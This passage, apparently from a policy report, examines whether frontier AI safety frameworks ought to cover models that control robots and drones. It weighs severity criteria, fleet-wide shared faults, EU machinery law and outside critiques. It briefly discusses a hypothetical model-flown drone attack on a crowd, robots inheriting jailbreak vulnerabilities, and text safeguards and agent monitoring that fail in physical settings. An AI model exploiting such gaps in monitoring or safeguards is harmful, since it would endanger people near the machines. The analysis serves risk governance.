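Meta has four very similar criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework influenced its list. Meta has no separate criterion for measurement, but its version of "plausible" requires at least one scenario that Meta can simulate.

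The table applies OpenAI's list to three of the earlier scenarios: the household robot that scalds a child, the faulty update to 10,000 delivery robots, and the drones that a model flies at a crowd.

| Criterion | A: household robot | B: faulty update | C: drone attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, for a single injury | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, by counting dangerous failures | Difficult, because shared faults may be rare | Largely, because simulated drone tests exist |
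| Severe | No | Only in the worst version | Not with 200 deaths |
| Net new | No | Doubtful, because ordinary software can also fail across a fleet | Yes, if one untrained person can replace several pilots |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes for one injury, but a large total would build up slowly | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI applies the criteria to a whole capability area, so one scenario that met all five would be enough for the framework to cover the control of machines. The drone attack comes closest, failing only on severity, and a much larger attack might meet that criterion too. OpenAI could therefore defend leaving robots out today, but that depends on how many people such an attack could realistically hurt.

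Meta gives a different reason, which is that methods of testing for physical autonomy are "too nascent", although its proposed drone test is itself a simulation. In effect, Meta adds a requirement that good tests already exist, while OpenAI's wording requires only that someone could build them.

Some tests do exist. Besides the drone and humanoid benchmarks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measures whether models controlling robots avoid harmful contact with people and animals and act safely around unlabelled substances or hidden objects. None of these tests has an agreed threshold for catastrophic risk, but a company could use them to start developing one.

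OpenAI also has "Research Categories" for abilities that don't meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and better tests for these, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Nuclear and radiological risk is on this list even though OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Robot control isn't on the list, and failing the five criteria can't be the reason, because the list is for abilities that fail them.

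### Most robot accidents are local

A robot can injure only the people it can reach, and someone nearby can often switch it off, whereas a pathogen can spread around the world. OpenAI set a high severity bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Staff who prepare for an engineered pandemic would have less time for that work if they also had to review every warehouse injury. This is a convincing reason to leave out scenario A.

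This argument is less convincing when thousands of machines run the same model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) warns of "monoculture", in which one or a few models become so dominant that their subtle flaws appear everywhere.

Suppose two fleets each have 10,000 robots, and each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. Failures are independent in one fleet, but in the other a shared fault makes every robot fail on the same day.

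| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Failures on most days | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Chance of 10 or more failures on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such day in five years | About 0.02% | About 17% |
| Failures on that day | Probably 10 | 10,000 |

Both fleets have the same expected number of injuries per robot, so a company that looked only at that figure would consider them equally safe. The fleet with the shared fault might even go years without an injury before it failed. A severity bar should therefore account for how many machines could fail together.

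Real fleets fall between these extremes. Robots in different places encounter different conditions, and a shared fault usually needs a trigger, such as an update. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides a robot system into physical parts, connecting software, decision-making, and cloud and data services, and examines how faults spread between them. A fault in a cloud service could reach every robot that depends on it, while a worn joint would affect only one. Sending updates to a few robots first would catch many shared faults, but not one that appears only in unusual weather months later.

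### Machinery law mostly tests the machine

A company could also argue that product-safety law already covers robots. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion. It said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would handle its own part through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The European Union's main law on machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which runs training on the new rules. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other laws in the EU, the UK and the US, and describes requirements for materials, emergency stops and protection against getting trapped in a machine. The Regulation also requires that autonomous machines stay within a defined task and movement space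 and that people can correct them at all times.

IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out that the Regulation's definition of machinery also includes software that acts as a safety component. If a model decides when a robot must stop for a person, the safety assessment should therefore include that function. If the model only decides which box to fetch and a separate controller handles stopping, the assessment can focus on the controller.

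Testing a robot's controller can be better than testing the model. A reliable limit on speed and force protects people even if the model behaves unexpectedly, and engineers can test that limit far more thoroughly than they can test everything a general-purpose model might do. This is probably the best argument for leaving ordinary robot accidents to machinery law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawmakers adopted in July 2026, removes machinery from the products directly subject to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will instead appear only in the Machinery Regulation.

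The European Commission still has to write those requirements, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own rules for AI in products start on the same date, so the change won't cause a delay if the Commission is on time. But for about 18 months, the new Machinery Regulation will apply without these additional AI requirements. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the consumer group BEUC said the wider package of changes created "dangerous loopholes", while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery.

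International standards and drone rules fill some of the gaps, but they also focus mainly on the machine or its operator:

| Law or standard | What it covers | Does it test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, and software that acts as a safety component | Only the part that performs a safety function |
| EU AI Act | Its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery | Not directly; similar requirements are due by August 2028 |
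| ISO 10218 | Risk assessment, stopping functions and safe design for industrial robots | No; it concerns the robot and its safety functions |
| ISO 13482 | Sensor reliability, handling of uncertainty and checks on decisions in service robots | Only indirectly, through the robot's behaviour |
| EU drone rules | Pilot training, and a remote pilot who is responsible for each flight | No |

Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to assess robots that reason for themselves. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) similarly criticises current standards for being narrow and focused on hardware. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds few comprehensive rules for humanoids and service robots, and little agreement on how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places.

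Machinery law also assesses one product at a time. If ten manufacturers build robots around the same model, a rare flaw in the model could go undetected in ten separate assessments. Only the model's developer could test for it once on behalf of all ten. The developer may also release a new version after the robots go on sale, and Perlo and colleagues ask who would be liable if a new model on old hardware injured someone.

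Machinery law does even less about a person who deliberately uses a well-made drone as a weapon, because the drone works as designed and the pilot does not intend to follow the rules for pilots. The legal argument therefore applies well to scenario A, partly to scenario B and barely to scenario C.

### The number of machines limits the damage

Robots are harder to copy than software because someone has to build, charge and repair each one. Perlo and colleagues note that batteries, onboard computing power and range of motion limit what robots can do, which gives designers some time to make them safer.

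Unless a fault is extremely dangerous, only a very large fleet of robots could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The lowest number of grave injuries that meets OpenAI's severity bar is roughly 2,000. If a fraction *q* of the robots in a fleet each gravely injures one person, the fleet needs 2,000/*q* robots to reach that number. That is 10,000 robots if one in five injures someone, 200,000 if one in 100 does, and 2 million if one in 1,000 does.

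This protection weakens as fleets grow. A fleet of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would pass 200,000 within five years. Perlo and colleagues add that AI could speed up the design and manufacture of better hardware. A developer that relies on this argument should track how many machines use its models and state the number at which it would reconsider. None of the five frameworks sets such a number.

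The argument is weaker for drones, which people can already buy and armies already use as weapons. Perlo and colleagues warn that armed AI systems could make it much easier for non-state groups to do serious damage. But they also note that autonomous military robots often use purpose-built AI. A safety framework for Gemini or GPT wouldn't affect a military drone that runs on its own specialised model.

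General models could still become more dangerous when someone connects them to equipment the developer doesn't have. Goemans and colleagues call this "asset gain" and list military hardware, sensors and actuators (the parts that move a machine) as possible assets. A model that seems harmless in a developer's drone simulator might do much more with a government's aircraft and targeting data. The developer could find this out only by working with the government, and even then the results might not apply to another country's equipment.

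### Thresholds for general ability may come first

A model that can coordinate drones or run a laboratory is probably also good at programming, so it may reach a threshold for hacking or AI research before it becomes dangerous through the machines it controls. GPT-6 Astra supports this argument. It was the model that passed all of Drone-Bench, and also the one for which OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI recognised that Astra required unusual care without needing a drone threshold.

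But the safeguards that follow are designed for the danger that triggered them. A filter for hacking tools is not designed to block a program that flies a drone around a field. Broader measures, such as tighter security and monitoring of everything a model does as an agent, are more likely to help. Even these may miss a dangerous flight if the developer has not defined what counts as one.

Safeguards that work in text may also fail when a model controls a machine. The kind of error that makes a chatbot give a wrong answer can make a robot drop an object on someone. Goemans and colleagues argue that these risks need a different approach from current model tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests support this argument, because models recognised danger less reliably in video than in written descriptions.

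Perlo and colleagues consider the objection that making language models safe would also make robots safe. They agree that the risks overlap a lot and report that robots can inherit language models' vulnerability to jailbreaks. But a safe language model can't make up for a faulty sensor, a poor choice of where to use a robot, or a manufacturer that neglects updates. The robot maker and its customers are responsible for those problems, which is also a reason not to expect a model developer's framework to solve them.

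The argument about general thresholds doesn't work for small, specialised models, such as one that only drives forklifts. These would never reach a cyber or research threshold, and most of the frameworks don't cover them anyway.

### A short list is easier to use

Each new category requires staff to develop threat scenarios, design tests, run them on new models and prepare safeguards in case a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" as an improvement and says more frequent releases call for tests that can keep up. Meta chose its criteria partly to make its framework practical to implement.

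Adding robots to the frameworks would be unusually expensive because tests on real machines take space, supervision and time, whereas a company can automatically ask a model thousands of biology questions. Goemans and colleagues, who favour new kinds of AI governance, acknowledge the objection that acting too early could stretch resources and create confusing, inconsistent rules. A poorly chosen robot threshold could also restrict thousands of farmers and surveyors without stopping a determined attacker.

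The opposing argument is that if a company waits for clear evidence of danger, it won't have a test ready when it needs one. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the decision to drop persuasion, argues that companies should evaluate risks "long before they become problems". With robots, there could be little warning, because models' drone skills have improved greatly within months. A company can update its framework quickly, but it would still need time to develop a test.

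In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object more generally to leaving out a risk on the grounds that it is poorly understood. They reviewed five frameworks from early 2025 or before and argued that a company should estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers it can't yet define. On this view, not knowing how to test for a risk is a reason for more caution, but a company could justify leaving it out with good evidence that the risk is below a certain percentage.

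Any such percentage for robots would be very uncertain today. But a developer could at least publish the facts behind its judgement, such as how many machines use its models, how much force they can exert and who can stop them. Collman and colleagues also give companies some credit for stating what they have left out. By that standard, Meta's entry on physical autonomy is better than saying nothing, though it commits the company to very little.

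Companies have less demanding options than adding a full category. OpenAI could add the control of machines to its Research Categories, which would require research but no immediate limits on releases. A company could also limit testing to the models it sells for controlling machines and its most capable general model. Either option would keep the main list of categories short and still give the company a test it could develop further.

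### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers mostly agree that robots need more attention, but they disagree about who should give it. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before robots go into public use. They also want each system to have a model card describing its training, test results and intended setting, an idea they borrow from frontier safety frameworks. They focus on the robot and the organisation using it, and don't suggest that developers' frameworks would be enough on their own.

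Goemans and colleagues come closer to criticising the frameworks. They discuss "embodiment gain", the abilities a model gains when connected to sensors and moving parts, and recommend that developers work with hardware manufacturers to adapt their tests. Nine of the paper's 11 authors list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, although the company's framework doesn't mention robots. The paper states the authors' position and doesn't commit the company to anything. The authors also treat embodiment as a problem that may become important in future, and recommend adding to model-level rules rather than replacing them.

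METR's December 2025 comparison lists the threats covered by twelve companies' policies, and none of the entries names robots or physical actuation. The most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nvidia makes the GR00T models for humanoid robots, but its entry lists cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Nvidia does say that its risk categories depend on a model's intended use and autonomy, so they could include robots. The comparison is now out of date for Meta, which added physical autonomy four months later.

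The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. No indicator is named for robots, though a new one covers military use of AI. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Meta's grade is lower than those of three companies that say much less about machines, so the grades are a poor guide to how well a framework covers robots. The index's broader criticism, that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, would still apply if a company added a robot category.

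Failure-First, a research project on AI failures, makes the strongest claim. Its Report 162 says that none of the five documents it examined treats embodied AI as a distinct risk, and calls this blind spot "universal". But only two of the five, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, are company frameworks. The other three are research papers, and the report did not examine Meta's framework.

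The report is right that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework has a threshold for a model that can control robots in general, but it gets some details wrong. It lists persuasion and model autonomy among OpenAI's risk areas, although the version it cites had replaced both. It also says that OpenAI has no threshold for physical actuation, but OpenAI's "Critical" biology threshold covers a model connected to laboratory equipment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework mentions robotics, but only as a field of research. The gap is not universal, since Meta's framework discusses physical autonomy.
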